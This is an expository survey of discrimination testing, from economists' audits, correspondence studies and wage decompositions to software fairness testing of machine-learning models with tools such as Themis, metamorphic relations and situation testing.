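# Surveys of discrimination testing and of fairness testing for machine-learning systems

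## What is tested, and which surveys describe it

Discrimination testing means checking, by experiment or data analysis, whether decisions depend on a person's sex, race, age or a similar characteristic. The decisions may come from an employer, a landlord, a bank clerk or a computer program. Fairness testing is the part of discrimination testing that deals with software. Testers run a system on chosen inputs and look for departures from a stated fairness condition. Most of the systems they test use machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer.

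Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to approve or refuse loans. A tester enters the application of a 34-year-old woman, with her income, her savings and the sum she wants, and the output is a refusal. The tester then changes only the sex field, from female to male, and runs the model again. If the output is now an approval, sex alone made the difference for this applicant. Researchers call such an input a discriminatory instance. Much of the literature on fairness testing is about finding these inputs quickly, and much of the rest is about kinds of unfairness that this test misses.

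### Basic terms

In the example, sex is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. Many papers call this a "sensitive attribute" instead. Which characteristics are protected depends partly on the law. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2014) explains that human rights laws name sex, race, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and many others. Migrant women may suffer both the underemployment common among migrants and the lower pay common among women, and the survey calls this combined disadvantage "compound discrimination". It reserves "intersectional discrimination" for treatment specific to a combination of attributes, such as stereotypes about Black women that don't apply to women or Black people in general.

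Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A restaurant that refuses to serve Roma people discriminates directly, because it treats people worse on a forbidden ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high-school diploma for an unskilled job that did not require literacy, which shut out most Black applicants. Such a rule can still be lawful. A transport company may require a truck-driving licence even though fewer women than men hold one, because the requirement serves a legitimate aim and is necessary for the job. In court, evidence that a rule adversely affects a group shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, who must then justify the rule in this way.

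The two-run loan test catches only a direct dependence on sex. If the bank deletes the sex field, every application passes the test, yet the model may still refuse women more often because of their incomes or employment histories. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, give the same example with age: a model that looks only at income and savings will approve a larger share of older applicants if they have more of both. They also cite a real case from 2016, when Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race explicitly, but it left out minority neighbourhoods because race correlated with the data it did use. A test can measure such a gap, but it cannot show whether the gap has a justification, as the truck-driving licence does.

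Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes. Group fairness requires that outcomes, or error rates, be similar across demographic groups. If a bank lends to 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the groups differ by ten percentage points, regardless of what happened to any single applicant. Galhotra and colleagues show how a group comparison can mislead. In their example, a lender approves 30% of purple applicants at random and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, so the group comparison shows no discrimination, even though the lender applies a different rule to each race.

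Two narrower conditions come up often in the testing literature. Causal fairness, in this literature, means that changing only the protected attribute leaves the output unchanged, which is what the loan test checks. Counterfactual fairness is stricter and requires the output to stay the same when the protected attribute and everything it causes change together. If an applicant's sex has influenced her salary, the tester must change the salary too, which requires knowing which features depend on sex and by how much. That knowledge is hard to get, so most testers check for causal fairness instead.

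Testers also differ in how much of a system they can see. In black-box testing they see only its inputs and outputs, as in the loan example. In white-box testing they also use the model's internals or its training data, and in grey-box testing they have limited knowledge of these. According to *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026), most research on fairness testing is black-box because few companies open their systems to outsiders. The paper adds that two biases inside a model can cancel each other out, which makes both hard to notice from the outputs alone.

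### Two literatures

The older of the two literatures mostly concerns decisions by people. Interest in measuring fairness grew in the late 1960s, when specialists in psychological measurement began to examine whether educational tests were fair, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recount in a survey also titled *Fairness Testing*. Economists, lawyers and statisticians have studied discrimination over roughly the same period, as have sociologists interested in its causes. Data miners, who search large databases for patterns, joined later. None of these researchers can observe, for example, how a landlord would have treated the same applicant if only the applicant's race had been different. They have to rely on other evidence, so Romei and Ruggieri sort the studies by how researchers collected their data, from plain observation to controlled experiments.

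Software removes the limit, because a program can process the same input again with one field changed, so the tester can run a true experiment on cause and effect. *Fairness testing: testing software for discrimination*, the 2017 paper by Galhotra and colleagues from which the software-engineering literature largely descends, starts from this idea. It introduces Themis, a tool that runs such experiments automatically. A user gives Themis a schema, which is a list of the input fields and the values each may take. Themis generates inputs from the schema and estimates, for example, the share of possible applicants for whom a change of race changes the decision. The user does not have to supply the right decision for anyone, because Themis only compares the two outputs with each other.

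Galhotra and colleagues deliberately use the word "discrimination" in a neutral sense. Software that tells cats from dogs should discriminate between them, and the user of Themis decides which attributes to test. Earlier measures, several of them from data mining, compared the outcomes of whole groups, and developers had designed algorithms to do well on those measures. Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 software systems, 12 of them from work that aimed to avoid discrimination, and found that even such systems could discriminate heavily by the causal measure.

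Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, date a surge of publications to this paper. More than nine in ten of the papers they collected appeared in 2017 or later. The timing does not prove that the paper caused the growth, since two public controversies, both cited in the paper, had broken out shortly before it. One was over Amazon's delivery areas and the other was over software that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

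### Fairness bugs and fairness tests

Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between the fairness condition its developers require and the actual one. They adapted this definition from Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), whose survey *Machine Learning Testing* defines bugs in machine-learning systems the same way for all required conditions, including accuracy and privacy. Other authors call a fairness bug a "fairness defect" or "fairness issue".

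A fairness bug therefore exists only relative to a requirement. The loan model without a sex field has no bug if the bank requires that a change of sex never change the decision, but it may have a serious one if the bank requires approval rates for men and women to be within five percentage points of each other. For group fairness, someone also has to decide how large a gap counts as a bug. Developers must choose which kinds of fairness to require, because some combinations are mathematically impossible to satisfy together.

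Chen and colleagues define fairness testing as any activity designed to reveal fairness bugs through code execution. The requirement to execute code excludes manual inspection, in which an expert reads the source code or documentation in search of bias, and formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a condition for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues counted any activity designed to reveal bugs as testing, whether or not it involved executing code.

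The boundary is not sharp in practice. Some researchers use verification techniques to generate test inputs, and Chen and colleagues include this work as a separate category. They also include programs that scan training data for bias, in which case the program serves as the test input. They leave out papers that discuss definitions of fairness without connecting them to testing. They also leave out papers on the diversity of software teams, because the survey covers what software does rather than how people make it.

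### The main surveys

Chen and colleagues describe theirs as the first comprehensive survey devoted to fairness testing. The other surveys cover it as part of a wider field. Zhang and colleagues treat fairness as one of several properties that a tester might check in a machine-learning system. Soremekun and colleagues focus on fairness but cover everything that engineers do about it, including repair, verification and writing requirements. Their survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but it analyses 164 papers, the same number as the preprint, whose search ended in early 2022. The publication date is therefore a poor guide to how recent its coverage is. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, map solutions to fairness problems across software engineering and ask how close these are to use in industry.

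*Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Alharbi and Abbadeni, 2026) covers work from 2010 to 2025 on detecting unfairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) is a broader survey of metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs of related inputs, and touches on fairness tests of language models.

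| Survey | Year | Scope | Classifying axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romei and Ruggieri | 2014 | Discrimination by any decision maker, across law, economics, statistics and data mining | Method of data collection; for observational studies, also the setting, such as employment or consumer markets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Testing of machine-learning systems for any property, fairness among them | Workflow, property, component, application |
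| Soremekun and colleagues | 2022; in a journal 2025 | All engineering work on fairness in learning-based software | Purpose, fairness measure, protected attribute, dataset and task, tools, level of access |
| Chen and colleagues | 2022; in a journal 2024 | Fairness testing of machine-learning software | Workflow, component |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 2025 | Solutions to fairness problems in software engineering | Research trends, research focus, viability in industry |
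| Alharbi and Abbadeni | 2026 | Detection of unfairness in machine-learning systems | Definition, type of problem, testing approach, testing level, dataset, research gap |
| Valença and de Souza Santos | 2026 | Reviews of fairness in software engineering, compared with the human sciences | Definition, metrics, social benefits, practices, challenges |

Testing takes up a modest part of the wider surveys. Soremekun and colleagues classified 20 of the papers they surveyed as testing, and Alharbi and Abbadeni classified about 30% of theirs that way. Valença and de Souza Santos found that only a few of the software reviews cover testing.

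The axes are also harder to compare than they look in the table. Chen and colleagues treat causal fairness as a form of individual fairness, whereas Soremekun and colleagues list it separately, so a claim that "individual fairness" dominates the field means something different in each survey. Alharbi and Abbadeni's testing levels need particular care because the body of their preprint counts 25 studies, or 38%, as input-level testing, while another version of the abstract gives the same share to integration testing. Integration testing ordinarily means checking whether a system's parts work together.

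### How to test and what to test

The most useful of these classifications goes back to Zhang and colleagues, who classified each paper by how the testing is done (the workflow), the property tested, and the part of the system tested (the component). Because the property is always fairness in a survey of fairness testing, Chen and colleagues keep only the other two axes, calling the workflow "how to test" and the component "what to test". For example, a study that generates artificial loan applications to test a trained model falls under input generation on the first axis and model testing on the second.

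They distinguish five components:

- the training data;
- the program that a developer writes to train the model;
- the framework, a library of ready-made learning algorithms that this program calls;
- the trained model;
- the ordinary software around it, such as data storage and user interfaces.

Most of the techniques they found test the model. They found none that test frameworks or the surrounding software for fairness.

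The workflow begins when the bank's engineers state a fairness requirement, for instance that changing an applicant's sex must never change the decision. Some software engineering researchers criticise how their field handles this step. Barcomb and colleagues argue that testers take their measures and demographic categories from Western settings and treat them as universal. Valença and de Souza Santos found that all 45 software reviews describe fairness in terms of how outcomes are distributed, while authors in the human sciences tie it to history and power relations. The criticism is persuasive because later steps in the workflow cannot repair a badly chosen requirement, and a model can pass every test while being unfair in a way the requirement doesn't cover.

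The engineers use the requirement to derive a test oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output passes or fails. Ordinary software tests can usually check each output by itself, but fairness tests have to compare outputs. Testing individual fairness requires pairs of applications, and testing group fairness requires a set of applicants with varied demographic characteristics. The engineers either sample these inputs from existing records or generate new ones, then run them through the model and record each violation.

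A run without violations may mean that the model is fair or that the tests were poor, so the engineers also assess test adequacy, meaning whether the tests have exercised the system enough. They record violations in a bug report to help them reproduce the fault, find its source and fix it. Then they test again to check that the repair worked and broke nothing else. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on two of these activities, generating inputs and designing oracles, and they describe the others as open problems.

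Once the model meets the condition, the bank releases it and the engineers begin runtime monitoring, in which they keep checking the condition on real applications as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues explain that testing before release is not enough because test data seldom represent future data fully, and some faults, such as lost data or delayed calls between programs, occur only in live use. For example, if the bank starts advertising in a new region, it will receive applications unlike any in its records, and the model may fail on them even though it passed its earlier tests.

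## How discrimination by human decision makers is tested

Romei and Ruggieri sort studies of human decisions into four classes, which differ mainly in how much the researcher controls. In an observational study, the researcher controls nothing and works from decisions that people have already made. In a quasi-experiment, the researcher controls some of the factors that might influence the decision, and in an experiment, ideally all of them. The fourth class, knowledge discovery, consists of data-mining methods that search large sets of decision records for signs of discrimination. These methods can be applied to data from any of the other three kinds of study.

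### Observational studies

Most studies of discrimination are observational and usually use data from public surveys or official records. The US Current Population Survey, for example, records each person's wages, education, experience and race, and many American mortgage lenders must publish data on the applications they receive.

The simplest test compares the success rates of different groups, but it can be badly wrong. Bickel and colleagues (1975) examined graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a clearly higher admission rate than women. The gap disappeared within individual departments. *Anti-discrimination learning*, an overview of causal methods, explains that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Romei and Ruggieri consider the departmental figures the right ones because the departments made the decisions.

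To compare people who are alike in several respects at once, economists use regression, which fits an equation to the records. A typical equation for wages is

ln W = β₀ + αR + β₁P₁ + … + βₙPₙ + ε

Here W is a worker's wage, and R is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The P terms are characteristics that bear on productivity, such as education and experience, and ε is the part of the wage these variables don't account for. Economists take the logarithm of the wage because a few people earn far more than the rest. If α is −0.10, members of the protected group earn about 10% less than other workers with the same measured characteristics. Economists then use a significance test to check whether chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

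Wennerås and Wold (1997) applied this method to fellowship applications at the Swedish Medical Research Council, which had funded 16 of 62 men and 4 of 52 women. They predicted each reviewer's score from the applicant's sex and publication record. A woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. Sandström and Hällsten (2008) analysed the council's applications from 2004, about a decade after those in the first study, and found a small advantage for women. Romei and Ruggieri report both results.

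#### Splitting a wage gap

An equation with a single α assumes that a year of experience raises everyone's pay by the same proportion. The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which two economists published separately in 1973, drops this assumption. The researcher fits one equation for the unprotected group (u) and another for the protected group (p), and then splits the difference between their average log wages:

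ln Wᵤ − ln Wₚ = Σ bₚ(Xᵤ − Xₚ) + [(aᵤ − aₚ) + Σ Xᵤ(bᵤ − bₚ)]

The X terms are each group's average characteristics, the b terms are each group's rates of pay for those characteristics, and the a terms are the constants of the two equations. The first sum is the explained part, the gap that would remain if both groups received the protected group's rates. The expression in square brackets is the unexplained part, which arises because employers pay the groups differently for the same characteristics. The method attributes this part to discrimination.

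Suppose experience is the only characteristic. Men average 12 years and women 10, each year adds 0.03 to a man's log wage and 0.02 to a woman's, and the constants are 2.50 for men and 2.45 for women. The average log wages are then 2.86 and 2.65, a gap of 0.21. The two-year difference in experience explains 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 of the gap. The remaining 0.17 is unexplained, with 0.05 coming from the constants and 0.12 from women's lower return on experience. The explained part rises to 0.06 if the researcher values the two years at the men's rate instead of the women's. Economists have proposed several ways to weight the two rates.

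#### What can mislead

The unexplained part includes every influence on wages that the equations leave out, so it does not measure discrimination directly. If men have more of a skill that employers value but surveys don't record, the effect of that skill on wages will look like discrimination. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Quillian (2006), whom Romei and Ruggieri quote, concludes that a decomposition is better at showing how much of a gap the measured factors account for than at measuring discrimination.

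Adding more controls can make the estimate worse, because discrimination may have affected the controls too. This problem is called included-variable bias. Suppose a firm gives bonuses mainly to men and a researcher controls for past bonuses. The regression then compares women with men who have the same bonus record, so the result leaves out any discrimination that worked through the bonuses.

Romei and Ruggieri discuss a medical study by Balsa and colleagues (2005), who used data on 11,664 patients to learn why doctors diagnosed minority patients differently. To represent doctors' prior knowledge, they added a measure of how common each disease was among similar people. For hypertension, this shrank the coefficient for race by 75%, which suggested that most of the difference came from doctors' use of prior knowledge. Romei and Ruggieri object that this knowledge may itself rest on biased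 diagnoses.

Researchers cannot always tell whether a control removes a confounding factor or hides discrimination. In American data, for example, the racial wage gap shrinks greatly when they control for scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, a test of cognitive skills. But there is little agreement on whether the test measures intelligence or the quality of a person's schooling.

Whether a study finds discrimination can depend on which variables it controls for. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added credit histories to the official mortgage data for more than 3,000 applicants. Many later studies used the resulting dataset and reached different conclusions depending on which variables they included. Goenner (2010) averaged the results over many models and found no significant evidence of racial discrimination. Results also depend on the sample. Weichselbaumer and Winter-Ebmer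 (2005) ran a regression on 263 papers about the gender wage gap, with each published study as a data point, and found smaller gaps in samples limited to new entrants to the labour market, to the public sector or to high-prestige jobs.

Another way to test lenders is to compare loan outcomes instead of modelling the lenders' decisions. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black borrowers it accepts should default less often than its white borrowers. Berkovec and colleagues (1994) found that Black householders were more likely to default, which seems to be evidence against discrimination. But only approved loans can default, so the sample already reflects the decisions being tested.

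Economists also want to know why decision makers discriminate. Taste-based discrimination comes from prejudice, while statistical discrimination occurs when someone who knows little about an applicant relies on the average of the applicant's group. Han (2011) used the Boston mortgage data to separate the two. He reasoned that a prejudiced lender would treat Black applicants worse however much it knew about them, while a lender relying on averages would do so less for applicants with longer credit histories. Race did matter less for those applicants, which points to statistical discrimination. Charles and Guryan (2008), by contrast, related the wage gap between Black and white workers in each US state to residents' answers to survey questions about race, and concluded that prejudice accounts for up to a quarter of the gap.

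### Audits and correspondence studies

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork about controls by designing the applicants. In an audit, they recruit pairs of testers who differ in, say, race but are alike in everything that should affect the decision. Both testers apply for the same job or flat, and the researchers record what each is offered. Romei and Ruggieri use the term "situation testing" for audits in which the testers meet the decision maker, though other authors use it for any comparison of people who are alike except for a protected attribute.

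Paired tests usually measure discrimination with a gross rate and a net rate. Suppose 100 pairs, each with one Black and one white tester, visit letting agents. In 30 cases the agent offers the flat only to the white tester, and in 10 only to the Black tester. The gross rate is 30%, the share of visits in which the Black tester did worse. The net rate subtracts the 10% in which the Black tester did better, giving 20%. This subtraction allows for differences that arise by chance, but it also lets discrimination in one direction cancel discrimination in the other.

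Bendick (2007) reviewed more than 30 such studies of employment in the United States. Romei and Ruggieri report his net rates as ranges:

| Groups compared | Net rate of discrimination |
|---|---|
| Black and white testers | 2% to 38% |
| Hispanic and Anglo testers | 12% to 25% |
| Women and men | 8% to 40% |
| Older and younger testers | 17% to 41% |

The figures leave out one study that found Hispanic testers were treated better; other researchers had seriously questioned that study's methods. The ranges all point in the same direction, but they are too wide to suggest a typical level of discrimination.

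Testers who meet the decision maker can note remarks and behaviour that reveal a motive, but such tests are expensive and depend on testers acting alike. Moreno and colleagues (2004) tried to make their testers more convincing by recruiting real job seekers from an employment agency's database. Some decisions, such as who gets a pay rise, cannot be tested this way because a tester would first have to work for the firm.

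The method works only if decision makers don't know they are being tested. Pager and Quillian (2005) compared employers' survey answers with their treatment of testers who applied for jobs. Employers who said they were more likely to hire a former offender were no more likely to do so in the audit.

#### Fictitious applicants

A correspondence study replaces the testers with written applications, which are cheaper and easier to match. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) prepared about 5,000 CVs and randomly gave each one a name typical of white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or of Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. They sent the CVs in response to newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago and counted invitations to interview. Romei and Ruggieri report callback rates of 10.08% for CVs with white names and 6.70% for equivalent CVs with Black names. Better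 CVs raised callbacks by 30% for white names and 9% for Black names.

Researchers have since used this design to study many other attributes and countries. Kaas and Manger (2012) applied for student internships in Germany and found that a German-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by about 14% compared with a Turkish-sounding one. Banerjee and colleagues (2009) found no significant differences by caste or religion in India. Booth and Leigh (2010) found that employers preferred women, but only for jobs in which women made up more than 80% of workers.

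The same design can help separate prejudice from reliance on group averages. Several researchers have answered rental advertisements with two kinds of email, one giving only a name and the other adding details such as a good job. The details reduced or removed the disadvantage of minority applicants, as expected if landlords had been guessing from the name. In the second stage of their study, Arai and colleagues (2008) gave the protected group's CVs two extra years of experience. The gap in callbacks disappeared for ethnic-minority women but remained for ethnic-minority men.

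Romei and Ruggieri name the lack of personal contact as the main criticism of correspondence studies. These studies also stop at the callback, so they cannot detect discrimination at the interview. The CVs can also introduce error, because a researcher who writes a few templates by hand tests employers' reactions to those particular templates. Lahey and Beasley (2009) built a program that generates varied CVs to reduce this problem.

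Romei and Ruggieri classify audits and correspondence studies as quasi-experiments because researchers cannot control factors such as who else applies. They add that quasi-experiments can establish only correlations, which seems too strict for correspondence studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to CVs at random, so the competition for a job was not systematically related to the name on the CV. Random assignment is the usual basis for inferring causation, and here it supports the conclusion that the names affected the callbacks.

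#### Differences that the researcher cannot match

Heckman and Siegelman (1993) raised a subtler objection. Testers in an audit may differ in ways that employers notice and researchers do not. Written applications remove that problem, but employers still have to guess at what the CV leaves out. Even if they expect the same of both groups on average, their guesses may be more spread out for one group than the other.

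A difference in spread alone can lead an employer to prefer one group. Suppose an employer expects people with a certain CV to score 60 on average at the job, whichever group they belong to. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points in group A and 10 in group B. If the job requires a score of 80, about 16% of group A will qualify but only about 2% of group B, so the employer will prefer group A. If the job requires only 40, about 84% of group A and 98% of group B will qualify, so the employer will prefer group B. The same pair of CVs can therefore suggest discrimination against either group, depending on how good the CVs are relative to the job's requirements.

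Neumark (2010) proposed a statistical test for this problem and applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. The test requires CVs of varying quality. If a group's unseen qualities are more spread out, a better CV should change its chances of a callback less. The researcher can therefore estimate the difference in spread by comparing how each group's callbacks respond to better CVs, and then separate the effect of spread from the effect of group membership. The method assumes that employers value a given improvement in a CV equally in both groups, which would be false if an employer discounted Black applicants' qualifications.

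Even if the objection is right, an employer who prefers group A because its members vary more is still treating otherwise identical applications differently because of group membership. In American employment cases, courts ask whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been equal. A correspondence study provides evidence on that question whatever the employer's reason. The objection is far more damaging to claims about the strength of prejudice, or about how the results would change with better or worse CVs.

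### Laboratory and natural experiments

Laboratory experiments give the researcher the most control. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had Israeli students play a trust game in pairs. One player received money and decided how much to pass on. The researchers tripled that amount, and the second player decided how much to return. The first players passed about three times as much, on average, to partners of European or American origin as to partners of Asian or African origin. The pairing was random, so other differences between the partners should even out. However, students playing for small sums may not behave like employers or landlords.

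Natural experiments draw on real situations that happen to be tightly controlled. Levitt (2004) studied 161 episodes of *Weakest Link*, a television quiz in which contestants vote one another out after each round. In the middle rounds, contestants benefit from voting out the weakest players, who add little to the jackpot. Near the end, they benefit from voting out the strongest, who are the most dangerous rivals. A contestant prejudiced against a group (taste-based discrimination) would vote against its members throughout the game, whereas one who relied on group averages (statistical discrimination) would do so only in the early rounds, before the other players' abilities became clear. The votes were consistent with statistical discrimination against Hispanic contestants and taste-based discrimination against older ones. However, game shows choose their contestants, and the setting may affect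 how they behave. When Antonovics and colleagues (2009) recreated the show in a laboratory to study how an opponent's sex affects performance, their results differed from those on television.

Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied orchestral auditions in which a screen hid the player from the jury. Romei and Ruggieri report that the screen increased women's probability of success. Because the jury could still hear the music but could not see the player's sex, a change in women's results suggests that seeing the players had influenced the jury. This inference holds only if the musicians who auditioned with a screen were comparable to those who auditioned without one, since a stronger group of women behind the screen would also have had more success.

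Romei and Ruggieri place the auditions among experiments, although the researchers only analysed hiring procedures that the orchestras had chosen. Many economists would call the audition study a quasi-experiment and a correspondence study an experiment. The labels are therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, and it is more useful to ask who or what determined the form in which the decision maker saw each applicant.

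### Searching decision records

All the methods described so far test a suspicion the researcher already has. Knowledge discovery instead searches a file of past decisions for groups and circumstances in which discrimination may have occurred.

The earliest approach, from Pedreschi and colleagues (2008), extracts rules of the form "A and B lead to C", where A is a protected group, B is a context and C is an unfavourable decision. One example is "race = Black and purpose = new car lead to credit = no". The program compares the protected group's refusal rate in a context with the overall refusal rate in that context. If a bank refuses 20% of all applicants who want a new car but 50% of the Black applicants among them, the ratio is 2.5. The program computes this ratio for many contexts and ranks the rules.

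The method can also work when the file does not record race. If an analyst knows from other sources that most people with little education in certain neighbourhoods belong to a minority, a rule about education in those neighbourhoods can stand in for a rule about race.

These rules do not account for differences among the people in a context. Black and white applicants for car loans, for example, may differ in income or debts. The search also produces many overlapping rules without an overall account of who suffers discrimination, and a program that checks thousands of contexts will find some large ratios by chance. Later versions of the method test each rule for statistical significance and filter out those that a genuine job requirement could justify. The ranking of the rules still depends heavily on the measure. Rankings differ most between the risk ratio, which compares refusal rates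 and which European courts favour, and the selection rate, which compares approval rates and which American courts favour.

#### Situation testing without testers

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, addressed both weaknesses by using people already in the file as testers. For each member of the protected group who received an unfavourable decision, their program finds the k most similar members of that group and the k most similar people outside it. It measures similarity with a distance function, which combines the differences in income, debts and other characteristics into one number. If the two sets of neighbours fared very differently, the program flags the person as a probable victim of discrimination.

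Suppose a bank has refused a woman a loan, and k is four. The bank refused three of the four women most like her, a rate of 0.75, and one of the four men most like her, a rate of 0.25. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the analyst's threshold of 0.2, so the program flags her. After repeating this for every woman the bank refused, the analyst can train a classifier on the flags to describe which kinds of applicant the bank treats unfairly. The analyst can also use the method to correct decisions in data before training a model on it.

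Four neighbours are too few for a precise estimate. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of about −0.1 to 1.1 around the difference of 0.5, which includes zero and even impossible values above 1. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the estimate is still very uncertain. With 32 neighbours on each side and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.71, entirely above the threshold. However, increasing k to reduce the uncertainty also brings in people who are less like her.

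#### Choosing what counts as similar

The result also depends on which characteristics the distance includes. If it includes telephone area codes, which play no part in the bank's decision, the test may select men who share the woman's area code but earn twice as much. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu therefore included only the direct causes of the decision, which they identified using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. If education affects the decision only by raising income, then matching on income is enough. They also accounted for how strongly each characteristic affects the decision.

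Leaving out a direct cause is just as harmful. *Anti-discrimination learning* gives an invented example in which a university admits applicants by test score and chosen subject. The admission rates of men and women differ by ten percentage points among applicants with low scores, and by the same amount among those with high scores. But men and women with the same score and subject have equal rates, so the gap comes from the subjects they choose. A distance based on test scores alone would therefore flag discrimination where the university treated men and women the same.

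Analysts can also make groups comparable by comparing people with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to the protected group. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) applied this method to decision records and found that accounting for confounding factors could raise or lower the estimated effect of group membership. *Anti-discrimination learning* warns that a propensity score can also increase bias if it includes the wrong characteristics. Analysts cannot identify these from data alone and need to know what causes what, as they do when drawing the causal graph.

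#### Whether all else should be equal

These methods all compare a woman with men who have the same income. Some legal scholars reject this comparison because being a woman may itself have lowered her income, which is also the reasoning behind counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) turns this criticism into a method for testing a model's recorded decisions.

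In one example, a model refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048. The method uses assumed equations for how sex affects salary and balance to calculate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. It then compares women who resemble her with men who resemble this hypothetical man. It also puts confidence intervals around the differences, because courts often want evidence that a result is not due to chance. In experiments, the method flagged more people than ordinary situation testing did.

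Alvarez and Ruggieri also used the method to examine discrimination on two grounds. A non-white woman might have to show that the model discriminates against her as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person. They found that this pair of tests misses people who suffer discrimination specifically as non-white women. Legal scholars had feared this because the law recognises claims on several separate grounds but not on their intersection.

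It is debatable whether the additional flags represent discrimination by the bank, because the bank did not set the woman's salary and income is relevant to whether she can repay. Ordinary situation testing tests whether the bank treats her worse than a man in her financial position, while the counterfactual version also counts disadvantages that arose before she applied. A regulator might use the ordinary version for a discrimination claim and the counterfactual version for a study of access to credit. The counterfactual version also requires equations that nobody can verify from the records. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no correct set of equations to check against, and they regard the equations as assumptions that experts and affected people should agree on.

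### Gaps and later reviews

Romei and Ruggieri's survey notes several open problems. Audits are rarely repeated over time, so they provide little evidence of whether discrimination is rising or falling. Economic models of wages take a worker's productivity as given and do not account for how earlier discrimination, such as poorer schooling, may have reduced it. Romei and Ruggieri also consider discrimination in large online social networks a promising subject for research. The counterfactual method partly addresses the earlier discrimination that wage models leave out, provided that people can agree on its assumptions.

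Data mining methods for detecting discrimination have been slow to move from research into legal practice. Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, argued that practitioners and lawyers would accept data mining only after researchers had produced case studies, better methods and an established procedure. Romei and colleagues had begun this work in 2012 by applying situation testing to research funding decisions. In 2025, however, Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote that causal fairness methods had still not been used outside academia.

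Later reviews have moved towards software. *Anti-discrimination learning* covers the discovery and prevention of discrimination in data. It classifies kinds of discrimination rather than kinds of study, separating direct from indirect discrimination and distinguishing effects on a whole system, a group or an individual. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, survey methods for fair AI, laws, standards and policy proposals, with an emphasis on the European Union. They use both "discrimination discovery" and "fairness testing" to mean detecting bias, and so do not distinguish searching records of human decisions from testing programs.

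Romei and Ruggieri's survey cites 422 works and gives far more space to experiments on people. Half of those works date from 2008 to 2012, so the survey was up to date when it appeared, but it covers none of the field experiments done since.

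## How a test decides that an outcome is unfair

When a loan model refuses an application, the refusal alone does not show whether it was fair. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling correct from faulty behaviour the test oracle problem. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out the right figure by hand, but nobody knows the right answers to a loan model's predictions in advance. Chen and colleagues found that fairness testers instead use two kinds of oracle: metamorphic relations, which compare the outputs of related inputs, and statistical measures, which compare results across groups.

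### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation links a change in a program's input to the change that should follow in its output. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so an engineer who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still test a sine program by running it on 1 and on π − 1. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a bug.

The usual relation in fairness testing is causal fairness, the condition behind the two-run loan test. If f is the model, a and a′ are two values of the protected attribute, and x stands for all the other features, the condition is

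f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x, a and a′

Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, estimates how often, across all possible inputs, changing only a protected attribute such as race changes the decision. They call this the causal discrimination score. However, a model that rejects everyone passes, and when two decisions differ, the test does not show which one was right.

Requiring identical results does not suit models that output a number, such as a credit limit, because a difference of one euro would count as a fairness bug. According to Chen and colleagues, Udeshi and colleagues let the tester set the largest acceptable difference. Perera and colleagues instead record the largest difference found in any pair. Free text is even harder to judge, so testers usually compare properties such as its sentiment.

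Some metamorphic relations do not change the protected attribute. A tester might add noise to recordings of speakers from different groups and check whether a speech recogniser's error rate rises more for one group than another. Chen and colleagues treat this as a form of group fairness, because the test compares how well the system withstands noise in each group. More recently, *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applied a metamorphic relation to small language models that look up documents before answering, and found fairness violations in all three models tested.

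Fairness through awareness is a more general condition that covers people who are merely similar:

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here d is the distance between applicants i and j, M(i) gives the probabilities of approval and refusal for applicant i, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If d is 0.05 and D is the difference in the probability of approval, a model that gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval may give the other at most 65%. A model with a fixed cut-off breaks the condition that D can't exceed d, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cut-off have chances of 0% and 100%.

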